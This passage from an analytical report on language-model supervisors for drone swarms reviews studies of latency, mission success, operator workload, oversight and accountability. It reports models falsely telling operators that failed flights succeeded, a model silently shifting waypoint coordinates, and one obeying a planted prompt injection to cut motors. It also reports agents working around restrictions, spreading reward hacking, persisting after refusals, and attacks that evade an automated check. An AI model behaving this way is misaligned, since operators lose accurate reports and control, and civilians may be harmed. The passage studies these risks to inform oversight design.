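Finally, the operator gets a report. In *UAV-SwarmAgent*, where the operator starts a whole mission with one sentence, the report includes the camera frames that might show the fire, accident or oil spill. Missions returned a median of 37 frames. In a typical wildfire mission, only 57% of the frames showed the fire. An operator who asks the swarm to "tell me when you find someone" could therefore get dozens of pictures to check.

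### Why the model doesn't fly the drones

An autopilot corrects a drone's balance and position hundreds of times a second, and a language model is far too slow for that. The models that Ramos Silva and Burke tested took a median of 0.6 to 3.1 seconds per response, with no guaranteed maximum. TACOS uses one model that takes an average of 9.3 seconds to make a plan and another that takes about six seconds to choose the next commands. Two drones 100 metres apart, each flying towards the other at 10 metres a second, would collide in five seconds, which is less than either of those times.

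TACOS therefore passes each destination to a conventional motion planner, which calculates collision-free paths. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, University of Bologna, 2026) left more of this work to the language model. The researchers asked six models to arrange ten simulated drones in a star, and chose distant destinations so that the drones' paths were likely to cross. GPT-5.2 and GLM 4.7 were the most successful. Over ten runs each, GPT-5.2 completed 60% and had three collisions, while GLM 4.7 completed 50% and had two.

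Delay also matters when the target moves. A rocket launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 250 metres in the 15 seconds TACOS takes to make a plan and choose its first commands.

Language models are also bad at timing a wait. Ramos Silva and Burke told models to hold a drone in the air for about ten seconds, and only 26 of 110 flights came within two seconds of that. A model can let time pass only by sending another request, so the length of the hold depended on how quickly the model responded, a problem that an ordinary timer would have solved.

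UAVgent, the system that Zhang and colleagues designed, has a particularly clear division of labour. At regular intervals, a language model checks whether the drones are doing what the operator asked, and it can change the formation they should hold. Between checks, each drone runs a simple controller that uses only the positions of nearby drones and targets. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the drones can stray from their formation:

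‖e(t)‖ ≤ e^(−λt) ‖e(0)‖ + (w/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

Here ‖e(t)‖ is the error in the drones' relative positions *t* seconds after a check, λ is the rate at which the controller corrects errors, and *w* is the largest disturbance, such as wind. Suppose the error starts at 20 metres, λ is 0.5 per second and *w* is one metre per second. The error can then be at most about 3.5 metres after five seconds and about 2.1 metres after ten.

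The proof covers the controller but not the language model. Zhang and colleagues assume a limit on how far the model's formation can differ from what the operator wanted. If the model picks the wrong car, the drones will follow that car in an accurate formation. The theorem also doesn't rule out collisions, and it assumes that the same drones stay within range of one another between checks. That assumption fails in one simulation, where three cars drive off in different directions, so the proof can't explain why the drones still regroup.

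### Four roles with different authority

A *translator* only chooses the command that best matches the operator's words. COLA does this when the operator orders the yellow drone home. The operator has already decided what should happen and can usually spot a mistake as soon as the wrong drone turns around.

A *planner* also chooses which drones do what, and in which order. In a test of TACOS, the operator asked the system to find a lost dog, starting with the most likely areas. The model sent a drone to the parks before the business district, although the operator had not mentioned parks. LLM-CRF also plans, but no drone moves until the operator approves the plan. The operator sees a short summary and can also read the model's reasoning and the code that will run.

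A *monitor* can change the mission while it is under way. When the three cars separated in the UAVgent simulation, the model redistributed 24 drones into three groups without a new order. In a simulated search for a missing person in a forest, it also enlarged the search area. That seems sensible for a lost hiker, but in the armed valley an operator may have drawn the boundary to keep the swarm away from a village, and would want to approve any change first.

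A reasoning model on board each drone would have the most authority, because it could keep making decisions after the radio link failed. None of the systems described here flew with one. COLA has a separate software agent for each drone, but the model behind those agents ran on a server, so a drone that lost its link would also lose its agent. *UAV-SwarmAgent* comes closer, with a small model that could run on a drone's computer, though it ran on a laptop in the tests. That model only estimates how likely a picture is to show things like flames or smoke, and doesn't plan.

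TACOS can switch between these roles during a single flight. It translates the instruction "Alfa, take off", plans a search for a dog and reassigns tasks when a drone fails. The operator types into the same box each time, so they may not realize how much they have just delegated.

### How often missions succeed

| System | Setting | Drones | Main result | Tested on operators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
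| UAVgent | Simulation | 8 or 24 | Six scenarios, no success rate | No |
| TACOS | Simulation | 6, 12 or 20 | Every take-off succeeded; search results varied with the design | No |
| TACOS | Indoor flights | 3 | Same first response in all ten runs, but later ones varied | No |
| Bologna framework | Simulation | 10 | 0% to 100%, depending on model and mission | No |
| LLM-CRF | Simulation | 3 | 94% with human review, 62% without | Yes, ten people |
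| COLA | Outdoor flights | 3 | One of four flights went entirely as planned | Observed, with no workload measurements |
| *UAV-SwarmAgent* | Simulation | 1 to 5 | Found the incident in 96% of missions | No |

The Bologna framework offers the best comparison between models, because Iannoli and colleagues ran each mission ten times per model and nobody intervened during the flights. In the first mission, the drones had to spread out to photograph an area of 400 by 300 metres, with a conventional planning tool to calculate the positions. In the irrigation mission, they had to collect sensor readings and decide whether to water a field. All the drones in use also had to land and switch off their motors at the end. These are the results for the four strongest models:

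| Mission | GLM 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph an area | 100% | 20% | 70% | 60% |
| Form a star | 50% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Irrigate a field | 90% | 40% | 50% | 30% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 8B, a small model that anyone can download, did worse overall, and neither completed the irrigation mission once.

Some of these failures came from carrying out the order, not from misunderstanding it. GPT-5.2 reached its photography positions in several runs, then often failed to land the drones and switch them off. In the irrigation mission, the rule was to water the field if the average humidity was below 57% or the temperature was above 30°C, which a single line of ordinary code would have applied correctly every time. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each collected all the readings in nine runs out of ten but made the right decision in only four. GPT-5.2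 tended to water too often and DeepSeek too rarely.

GPT-5.2's score for photographing the area rose from 20% to 100% when Iannoli and colleagues took away the planning tool. But they also made the test much easier by requiring only one drone to take off and land inside the area, so the result doesn't show that the model plans better without the tool.

Newer models may well do better. *UAV-SwarmAgent* used Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8 Max, and the drones found the incident in 244 of 255 missions. Its task was simpler, however, with no more than five drones and no wind, batteries or obstacles. The researchers also tuned the image detector on the test maps. In five of the 11 failures, the language model placed no waypoint near the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the detector missed it.

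Reliability also depends on how the work is divided between models. Nazzari and colleagues tested the TACOS system in 50 simulations with each of three fleet sizes, using the open model gpt-oss. The drones had to find a suspect hiding in a car, and one drone failed partway through. TACOS succeeded more often when one model planned and a second issued the commands than when a single model did both, because the single model kept giving different drones the same task. The system received the positions of every car, tree and building in advance, so these results don't show whether it could find anything with a camera.

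Under a US Air Force contract, Ludwig and colleagues tested COLA on three small aeroplanes that take off vertically, with GPT-4o as the model. On the first flight, wind made one aircraft miss its last waypoint, so it never started its return and someone had to override the system. On the second and third, the model did not take control from the human pilots after take-off and reported that safety conditions had not been met, possibly because of a discrepancy in the altitude data. The team revised the model's instructions, and the fourth flight went as planned, even when the operator unexpectedly called one aircraft home and gave its waypoints to another. Each aircraft had its own safety pilot in addition to the operator, so the flights needed more people than drones.

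An ordinary script can fly a routine mission better than a language model. Ramos Silva and Burke compared 11 model configurations with a script, flying one simulated aircraft at a time. The script passed all eight of its missions on ArduPilot, a widely used autopilot, and flew them faster than the models and with exact timing. Eight of the 11 configurations passed at least 90% of their routine flights, also on ArduPilot, but only one did when the aircraft had to hold for roughly the required ten seconds. The models were more useful when the task wasn't fixed in advance. When asked to fly to the nearest hospital and return, they used a map service to find it and succeeded in 37 of 51 attempts.

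### What operators gained

Only LLM-CRF has results from a controlled test with operators. Ji and colleagues recruited ten operators, from novices to experts. In each mission, one drone mapped obstacles, a second looked for survivors with an infrared camera, and a third relayed the radio signal. A single collision or broken link counted as failure. Each operator tried ten disaster scenarios with each of four methods, for a total of 400 trials.

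The operators succeeded in 87% of the missions when they wrote the drones' code by hand. The language model, Qwen-14B-Chat, succeeded in 11% without help. Giving it rescue knowledge and worked examples raised that to 62%. When an operator also reviewed the plan and could have it corrected before launch, success reached 94%.

Reviewing the plan improved results by 32 percentage points and took an average of 76 extra seconds, which is a strong argument for review. Part of the benefit came from information that the model didn't have. Patches of dangerous wind that appeared at random during the flight caused half of the failures without review, and an operator who had received a weather alert could tell the system to avoid part of the area. An operator with only the model's summary might have added much less.

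The language model cut the average mission time from 1,295 seconds with hand-written code to 463, but this comparison overstates its advantage because rescuers don't normally write Python during a flood. A fairer comparison would be with a map on which the operator marks an area, as Ukraine's cargo-drone pilots do. The language model's success rate was also seven points higher than manual coding's, but that difference could be due to chance.

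The operators' average workload score on a standard questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 100, fell from 71.2 with manual coding to 28.3 with the full system. That is a drop of 42.9 points, or about 60%, not the 42.9% that Ji and colleagues report. It is less clear how reviewing the plan affected the workload. Their table gives a score of 42.8 without review and 28.3 with it, but their text says the human check added slightly to the workload.

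COLA's flights suggest that operators may behave differently under pressure. When the model refused to take control, the operator kept repeating the command, which had not happened in simulation. Ludwig and colleagues concluded that operators need clearer confirmations and another way to control the drones. The interface let operators read the exact instructions the model had received and its response, but an operator with three drones hovering in the wind has little time to read them.

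For the other swarm systems, the benefit to operators is an assumption. Nazzari and colleagues expect TACOS to reduce a pilot's workload, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that UAVgent greatly reduced human involvement, but neither team measured how operators performed.

### Misread orders and altered facts

In *Team Players*, an article on the Pentagon's orchestrator challenge, Strachan warns that language models tend to fill gaps in an order and that small differences in wording could change the order's meaning. One of the Pentagon's examples is an order to shadow a ship at 20 kilometres and avoid radar exposure. If the ship's radar reaches further than 20 kilometres, the drones can't do both, and the order doesn't specify which matters more.

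The same order can also produce different missions. In the ten real flights with TACOS, the operator asked the system to keep monitoring the dog and notify its owner. Sometimes it sent one drone to watch the dog, and sometimes it sent two and flew the third to a villa. Neither response is absurd, but an operator can't learn from practice what an order will do if the result keeps changing. More specific orders reduced the variation, according to Nazzari and colleagues, though they lose some of the convenience of plain speech.

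Models can also invent or alter facts. In a prototype of *UAV-SwarmAgent*, one model changed the scale of the waypoint coordinates without reporting it, which shifted every route. The designers then moved those calculations into fixed software. The finished system also rejects answers that look too regular, such as a row of evenly spaced "buildings", because the model has probably made them up. In the valley, shifted coordinates could send drones to the wrong bank of the river, and the plan might still look reasonable to anyone who read only the summary.

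### False reports of success

The most worrying result comes from Ramos Silva and Burke's tests, which used one aircraft at a time rather than a swarm. Based on the flight records, they judged that 124 of 1,037 flights had failed. In 62 of those failures, the model reported success to the operator. Even if it reported every successful flight correctly, about one in 16 of its success reports was false.

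The software around the model caused some of these errors. In five cases, the server sent the model a false message that the mission was complete. In 23 others, the server's message was true but easy to misread, most often the word "success" when a drone had accepted a command but had not yet moved. In the remaining 34, nothing from the server supported the model's claim. One model declared its mission complete and, in the same message, gave a position 1,209 metres from the launch point.

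Iannoli and colleagues added automatic reminders after early failures of this kind. If a model tries to end the mission while a drone is still in the air, the software prompts it to check again. Even with the reminders, some missions ended too early.

A false report from the model doesn't get the operator's attention the way a crash does. If the model lists a farm as searched when no drone reached it, the rescuers will look elsewhere. Such errors become harder to find as the swarm grows, because the operator relies more on the model's summary and less on individual drones.

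### Misleading text and images

A language model receives both its orders and its information about the world as text, so someone who can add text to that information may be able to give the model orders. This attack is called prompt injection.

Ramos Silva and Burke planted a message with instructions to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 metres and erase the flight logs. Their server required the model to confirm the motor cut by returning a one-time code. With its reasoning mode off, Grok 4.20 returned the code and cut the motors in all ten trials, though the simulated aircraft was still on the ground. With reasoning on, it refused every time. Limits that the models couldn't change, such as the geofence, held throughout.

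In a centralised swarm, the same attack could affect every drone at once. An attacker might not need network access. LLM-CRF, for example, uses a second model to turn the drones' video into descriptions for the planner, so words painted on a roof could end up in the planner's input. Ramos Silva and Burke planted their message as text, so their results don't show how often a painted sign would work. An enemy can also mislead a swarm with a decoy, such as a wooden copy of a rocket launcher.

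### Evidence from other kinds of agents

A language model supervising a swarm might also work around its restrictions or cheat on its task, as AI agents did in two recent studies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude models worked around restrictions, for example to get data that required a fee. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that cheating on programming tasks spread between agents that could see one another's work. Neither study involved drones, so they don't show how often a swarm's supervisor would do the same. But if one agent marked a farm as searched without checking it and others copied the shortcut, the operator's map could show the search as finished when most of the valley hadn't been searched.

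## Does a language-model supervisor remove the human from the loop?

A language-model supervisor usually doesn't remove the human from the loop in the formal sense, since the operator still gives the orders and may still have to approve every strike. The stronger claim is that oversight becomes nominal anyway, because the operator approves what the model proposes but no longer has the information, time or power to change the outcome. That claim could be true even if the operator has an "approve" button and the model never fires anything by itself.

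Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asks in Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026) what supervision would ensure that operators use their own judgment and don't just provide "a rubber stamp for the machine's recommendations". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes a more general argument about AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. It argues that the presence of an overseer doesn't make oversight reliable, and that long use of agents wears down the skills an overseer needs.

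A language-model supervisor could remove a swarm's operator from the loop in at least six ways. Experiments with coding assistants and question-answering support several of them, but most of the six also depend on settings that a commander chooses. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a system that can run with a human in, on or out of the loop, "depending on the preference of the operator". A language model makes it easier to drift from one of these settings to the next, but doesn't force the change.

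### Approving in batches

A language model that assigns tasks and plans routes lets one person direct more drones. But when too many of its proposals are waiting for approval, that person can keep up only by approving several at a time or barely looking at each.

The clearest evidence comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding assistant approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers use the assistant and swapped one request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

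These figures probably exaggerate how careless a strike operator would be. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, since soldiers get tired too.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that sends a reviewer five actions to approve with one that sends hundreds. By the 300th routine request, the reviewer is clicking "approve" from habit, so the safeguard that sends more requests can let more harm through. An army could therefore weaken oversight by requiring approval for every change of route as well as every strike.

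Asking the operator to approve larger units of work may help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of single requests. Plans may need more changes, but they are also easier to judge. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action. An operator who lets one drone leave to recharge may not realise that it was the only one filming the house beside the launcher, while a map of the whole plan would show the gap. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting people review related actions together. Grouping works less well for strikes, because knowing that nobody lives beside the first launcher doesn't help the operator judge the second.

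### Choosing what the operator sees

Nobody can watch 100 video feeds, so a language-model supervisor picks the sightings that reach the operator and summarises the rest. The operator can refuse a bad proposal but can't object to an omission they don't know about. The summary may also be false, as in the single-drone tests where models reported half of the failed flights as successes.

Fast planning software creates a similar problem. In a 2025 US Air Force experiment called DASH-2, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem, according to Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. No commander will read 300 plans, so a person or a program has to discard nearly all of them first. That selection is important because some of the AI-generated plans would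 not have worked, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Neither account says whether the programs used language models.

People filter information too. A staff officer briefing a general leaves out almost everything, and an operator would miss more watching 100 raw feeds than reading a good summary. But a general can ask a second officer, who will probably have noticed different things. A single model that sorts the pictures from all 100 drones may leave out the same thing from every feed.

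The filter does the least harm when the operator can bypass it. Mitchell and colleagues write that keeping a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only "if the human can independently see into the loop". For a swarm, the operator would need to be able to open any drone's video and have time to do so.

### Reading a vague order

An operator might say, "Don't let those lorries leave." The model then has to choose whether to follow the lorries, block the road or propose a strike, and that choice is more important than the operator's decision to act.

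A language model can misread even short orders. In *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026), the system struggled to distinguish "abort", which ends the mission and makes the drone return or land, from "suspend", which makes it hover. If the operator said "halt" or "stop what you are doing", the model could choose either. In the armed valley, an operator who meant to call off an attack might only have paused it.

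Armed forces can reasonably answer this objection by pointing out that commanders have always let subordinates interpret orders. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes mission command, a doctrine whose central principle is "what not how": the commander states the purpose and the desired result, and subordinates work out the rest. On this view, a vague order to a swarm is no worse than one to a lieutenant. But the lieutenant has trained with the commander and knows which liberties the commander would accept, while a model may have little to go on except the words of the order.

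The model can also ask for clarification. *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) describes an interface in which the language model only turns speech into instructions for a separate planner. Given the order "get that robot over there to handle it", the model asked which robot and where. *CLEAT* (2026) presents a method for training agents to ask useful questions. The trained agent asked a question before answering 85.6% of vague instructions, a higher rate than the methods it was compared with, but it still answered about one in seven without asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that models differ widely in how they seek clarification.

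Asking questions may help agents least with constraints, such as "stay 500 metres from the school", where clarification matters most for a strike. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates how much agents would improve if they received the information they asked for. When the goal was unclear, the share of work they completed rose by 15.4 percentage points. When a constraint was unclear, compliance with constraints rose by only 4.5 points.

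### Acting when nobody answers

If the operator doesn't answer in time, the swarm can either wait or go ahead. If it goes ahead by default, the operator's silence counts as consent, and the operator is more likely to be silent when the model has given them too much to review.

Busy people often choose this default for themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents that work on computer files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of permission requests in a session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, for example the name of a script but not what it would do. These reports don't show how often agents cause harm, because people don't report sessions that go well. Anthropic's figures suggest that the habit is common, though, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code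 sessions start in a mode that skips the requests altogether.

Some experimental swarms have no approval step during the flight. Iannoli and colleagues designed theirs to run from take-off to the end of the mission without human intervention. That is reasonable for simulated drones that water a field, but the same design would leave the operator out of the loop for a strike unless someone added a way to stop it.

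Using a language model as supervisor doesn't require letting the swarm go ahead by default. Patriot had an automatic mode long before these models existed, and a commander can just as easily tell a swarm to hold unless someone approves. With or without a language model, commanders can be tempted to let the swarm go ahead so that no launcher escapes. The model does add one technical risk, because it is bad at timing a wait. It could cut a 30-second veto window short unless an ordinary timer counts the seconds.

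### Explanations that raise trust

Older targeting software might label a vehicle as a launcher and show a score. A language model can add a paragraph of reasons for the label, and that paragraph may read just as well when the label is wrong.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on 308 people. Participants answered difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from an invented model called Theta. Theta's answer was right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and links to sources. The table shows the results for wrong answers.

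| What came with the wrong answer | Participants who agreed with it | Likely to ask a follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 25.6% |

The explanation increased agreement with wrong answers by less than five percentage points. It had a much larger effect on people's willingness to ask anything further, which may matter more for an operator who can find a mistake only by asking for another picture. Explanations also raised agreement with Theta's correct answers, from 67.2% to 78.2%. Agreement with wrong answers was very high partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong on their own.

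Showing sources reduced participants' reliance on wrong answers, even though they opened the sources only about a quarter of the time. That result may not hold everywhere, since *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support.

People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. According to one explanation, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. This is only partly reassuring, because a newer model will probably contradict itself less often, leaving readers with fewer clues when it is wrong.

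*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, shows that it matters which parts of a model's work people see. The researchers built an AI fact-checker and tested it on 1,918 sentences. It was right 87.7% of the time, against 75.1% for individual people. But people working without it did better on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. The researchers then gave separate groups different parts of its output for those 280 sentences.

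Showing people only the search results and quoted evidence worked best. This raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker was right and did not reduce their accuracy when it was wrong. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when it was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided reviewers when it was wrong. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about, and giving people the evidence for the rest, produced 91.3% accuracy overall, better than either alone.

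Once reviewers had practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the reasoning, verdict and confidence score made them less accurate than when they worked alone. An army can't assume a display that helps new operators will also help experienced ones.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar problem on 122 hard questions that a system had referred to people because its model was unsure. The model got 76 of them wrong. Participants who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more often than not, so human review was least reliable on the questions that most needed it.

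*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that language models will erode human deliberation in military headquarters in the same way, even when people remain formally in the loop. The direct evidence is thin. The cep think-tank paper *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* refers to overconfident targeting recommendations in live operations but calls the evidence preliminary. The West Point cadets described earlier resisted wrong advice fairly well, and as a group they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed. But their adviser gave them only a recommendation, with no written argument for it, so nobody knows how they would have responded to a short, persuasive one.

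Explanations can also expose mistakes, which is the main argument for keeping them. An operator who reads "launcher, because of the long tube on the lorry's bed" knows to look at the tube, and may see that it is a drainpipe. This explanation helps because it refers to something the operator can check, whereas a paragraph about "patterns consistent with hostile activity" gives the operator nothing to look for.

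### Supervising the supervisor

When the model also takes over monitoring, the person supervises the model rather than the swarm itself. In the disaster-response design by Sadik and colleagues, for example, the same model interprets the task and monitors the mission. If it misinterprets the task, it may also monitor the wrong thing and report no problems.

The operator may gradually lose the ability to notice problems, as Bainbridge warned about automation in general. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer" and describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train the next model on them, tired reviewers will reward reports that are short, confident and easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues infer this risk from how companies train models and do not demonstrate it in a deployed system.

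Refusing a proposal may not stop an agent from pursuing the same goal either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed software practitioners about how they give agents permission. One had refused several requests, but the agent kept trying other approaches, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. A swarm operator who refuses a strike on a lorry might likewise get a proposal from another drone to strike the same lorry, with a new justification.

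The strongest argument for automated monitoring is that human monitoring is often poor. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline over a session. It stopped 800 commands that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six that the check would have allowed, so adding them as a second safeguard would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

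That is a strong result for clearly dangerous commands, but a strike can be unlawful for reasons that don't appear in the request, such as a family sheltering in the next building. Anthropic's check also missed 12% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to get past it, and 7% after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often let users choose only between constant requests for permission and a language-model reviewer over which they have little or no control.

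Delegating the monitoring doesn't have to end human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's data showing that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. For a swarm, this would move the operator from in the loop to on the loop. That could work for an hour-long search, but an operator has little time to interrupt a drone ten seconds from its target.

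### The case for a language-model supervisor

A language model can also make oversight more effective, most obviously by taking over routine work. Suppose an operator spends 45 minutes of every hour on routes and batteries and has 15 minutes left to review 30 proposals. That is 30 seconds per proposal. If the model cuts the routine work to 15 minutes, the operator has 90 seconds per proposal. But if the commander triples the number of drones, and the number of proposals triples too, the operator is back to 30 seconds.

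American experience with other software suggests that commanders will often choose speed over more checking. According to Kahn and colleagues, the targeting system Maven let 20 people match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. The army could have kept more of those people to check targets. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and an analyst quoted by Gulf News said American forces struck as many as 1,000 targets a day. Many teams worked in parallel, so that figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target.

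A second advantage is that people who can't program can set limits in plain words, such as "no strikes east of the river before the buses leave". But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which tested AI agents on computers, found that agents overreached more often when users wrote such standing rules than when they approved actions one by one. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules, users had approved 133 when the agent asked them, as the rules required.

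For a swarm, then, a firm limit is safer than "ask me first". The operator can state the limit in words, but fixed software should enforce it, and a map should show how the model interpreted "the river". *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) takes a similar approach. It combines a language model with temporal logic, a formal language for rules about order and timing. Operators can correct the map labels, the task breakdown and the drone assignments, and a separate program monitors the timing rules during the mission. Operators therefore check the plan at a few points where a mistake would spread, without having to steer the drones.

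The model can also answer questions and give warnings that older software couldn't. A conventional alarm might report that drone 14 has changed position. A language model could add that no drone is now watching the house the operator was worried about. An operator who can read the model's plan can also correct it. In Ji and colleagues' rescue system, human review made success much more common, which is hard to reconcile with the view that approval is always a formality. But some missions failed even after review, and an operator can approve a faulty plan, so Ji and colleagues go too far when they write that the approval step completely removes the risk of the model introducing errors during execution.

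Human planning is not automatically safer, either. In another Air Force experiment, DASH-3, 97% of the best software's plans were viable and tactically valid, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The Air Force doesn't say whether the software used language models, and a viable plan may still be unlawful.

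Finally, the realistic alternative to a language-model supervisor may be a weapon that nobody supervises. De Roucy-Rochegonde points out that an anti-personnel mine already acts autonomously, because it explodes whenever someone steps on it. The ten drones in the reported test near Bakhmut also had no supervisor after launch. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a newer approach, the Hivemind software from the American company Shield AI. Hivemind is meant for places where jamming blocks communications, and it doesn't wait for an operator's commands. In a test in Oklahoma, it started from a general plan, then changed the drones' courses and redistributed targets among them in flight. Compared with Hivemind, a language-model supervisor that has to refer every strike to a person looks like a cautious design.

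The comparison is fair only if the swarm has a working radio link. When jamming cuts the link, a language model on the ground can't pass the swarm's requests to the operator or send back a refusal. When the link works, the army has alternatives to a language model, such as a map, ordinary planning software or several human reviewers. The argument from unsupervised weapons therefore supports keeping a link and a person, and a language model is only one way of helping that person.

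### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the swarm in the armed valley finds 1,000 vehicles and other objects, of which 20 are lawful targets. If the model flags 95% of the lawful targets and 2% of everything else, it proposes 19 correct strikes and about 20 wrong ones (2% of 980).

A supplier could truthfully call this model 98% accurate, because it classifies about 979 of the 1,000 objects correctly. But about half of its 39 proposals are wrong, because harmless objects outnumber targets by 49 to one. An operator who has heard "98% accurate" might expect only one wrong proposal.

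| Share of wrong proposals the reviewer rejects | Wrong strikes approved |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| 13.6%, the rate for Anthropic's testers | 17 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 90% | 2 |

A person is in the loop in every row, and all 39 strikes need that person's approval. Whether the oversight is effective depends on how many wrong proposals the person can recognise. If the model's confident explanations lower the share of wrong proposals a reviewer rejects from 90% to 50%, eight more wrong strikes go ahead, even though the model is no less accurate. If the time the model saves instead raises that share from 50% to 90%, eight fewer go ahead.

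A better model can make up for weaker review. If the model flagged only 0.5% of the harmless objects, it would make about five wrong proposals, and a reviewer who rejected half of them would approve two or three. This assumes the reviewer stays just as alert, which is doubtful because people tend to check less carefully when software is usually right. The harmless objects the model still flags may also be the ones that look most like real launchers.

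The reviewer can't catch the one lawful target that the model didn't flag, because it never appears on the screen. If the 20 objects were survivors of the flood, one person would be left behind. The reviewer would also need about 20 minutes to check all 39 proposals at 30 seconds each, or more than three hours at five minutes each.

### What swarm tests have left out

No published experiment has compared how many wrong strikes trained operators approve when they oversee the same armed swarm with and without a language-model supervisor. Most of the case that such a supervisor makes human oversight nominal is therefore inferred from other kinds of research.

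| Route to nominal oversight | Shown in other fields | Shown with drones | Not tested on swarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches | Testers missed most dangerous commands, and more as sessions went on | Pilots lost track of drones as fleets grew | Whether strike reviews get worse as a model lets fleets grow |
| Selection | People can't easily judge an action without its context | Models reported failed single-drone flights as successes | How often operators notice what a summary omits |
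| Vague orders | Agents sometimes go ahead without asking | A voice system confused "abort" with "suspend" | Whether operators catch a misreading before a strike |
| Defaults | Users switch approvals off | Operators missed problems in a small simulation with a 30-second veto and no language model | How a language model changes the use of a veto |
| Explanations | They increase agreement with wrong answers | No direct evidence | Whether they lead trained operators to approve wrong targets |
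| Monitoring | An automated check caught far more than people did | Plan review improved simulated rescues with three drones | Whether operators lose skills over months of use |

The inference is strongest for tiredness and overload, which affect people in many jobs and already appear in drone studies. It is weaker for explanations, because trained operators may resist persuasive text better than the online participants in these experiments did. Operators can also check the text against video if they have time to watch it.

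The tests may not happen unless someone requires them. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) compares buying a flight-planning program with buying targeting AI under the Pentagon's process for acquiring software. Someone who reviews a flight plan mainly checks that the program calculated the route correctly from known figures for fuel, weight and weather. Someone who supervises targeting AI has to judge recommendations that are only probably right, recognise conditions the system can't handle, and keep real authority to override it. The study found that the standard documents don't clearly require any of this, so the Pentagon could buy a language-model supervisor without measuring how many wrong targets its operators catch.

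## Who is responsible when a supervised swarm kills the wrong people?

An operator's approval gives investigators someone to question after a swarm kills civilians, but it doesn't show that anyone committed a crime. International criminal law mostly punishes people who did wrong intentionally or knowingly. When a mistake passes from a commander through a language model to a hurried operator, an international court may be unable to convict anyone, even if several people made poor decisions and their state broke the laws of war.

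### The depot

In a hypothetical case, an army wants to destroy rocket launchers parked in an enemy supply depot on the edge of a town. The commander tells the swarm's language-model supervisor to "clear the depot", meaning the launchers. The model interprets this as an order to destroy every vehicle inside the fence and creates 12 strike tasks. The operator sees a summary, "12 vehicles in depot, ready to strike", with one button that approves all 12 and a link to video of each. The operator approves the batch after 40 seconds. The ninth vehicle is a minibus where four civilians are sheltering, and a drone kills them.

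| Who | What they knew | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | The launchers were there; the model sometimes read orders too broadly | The wording of the order and the decision to use the swarm |
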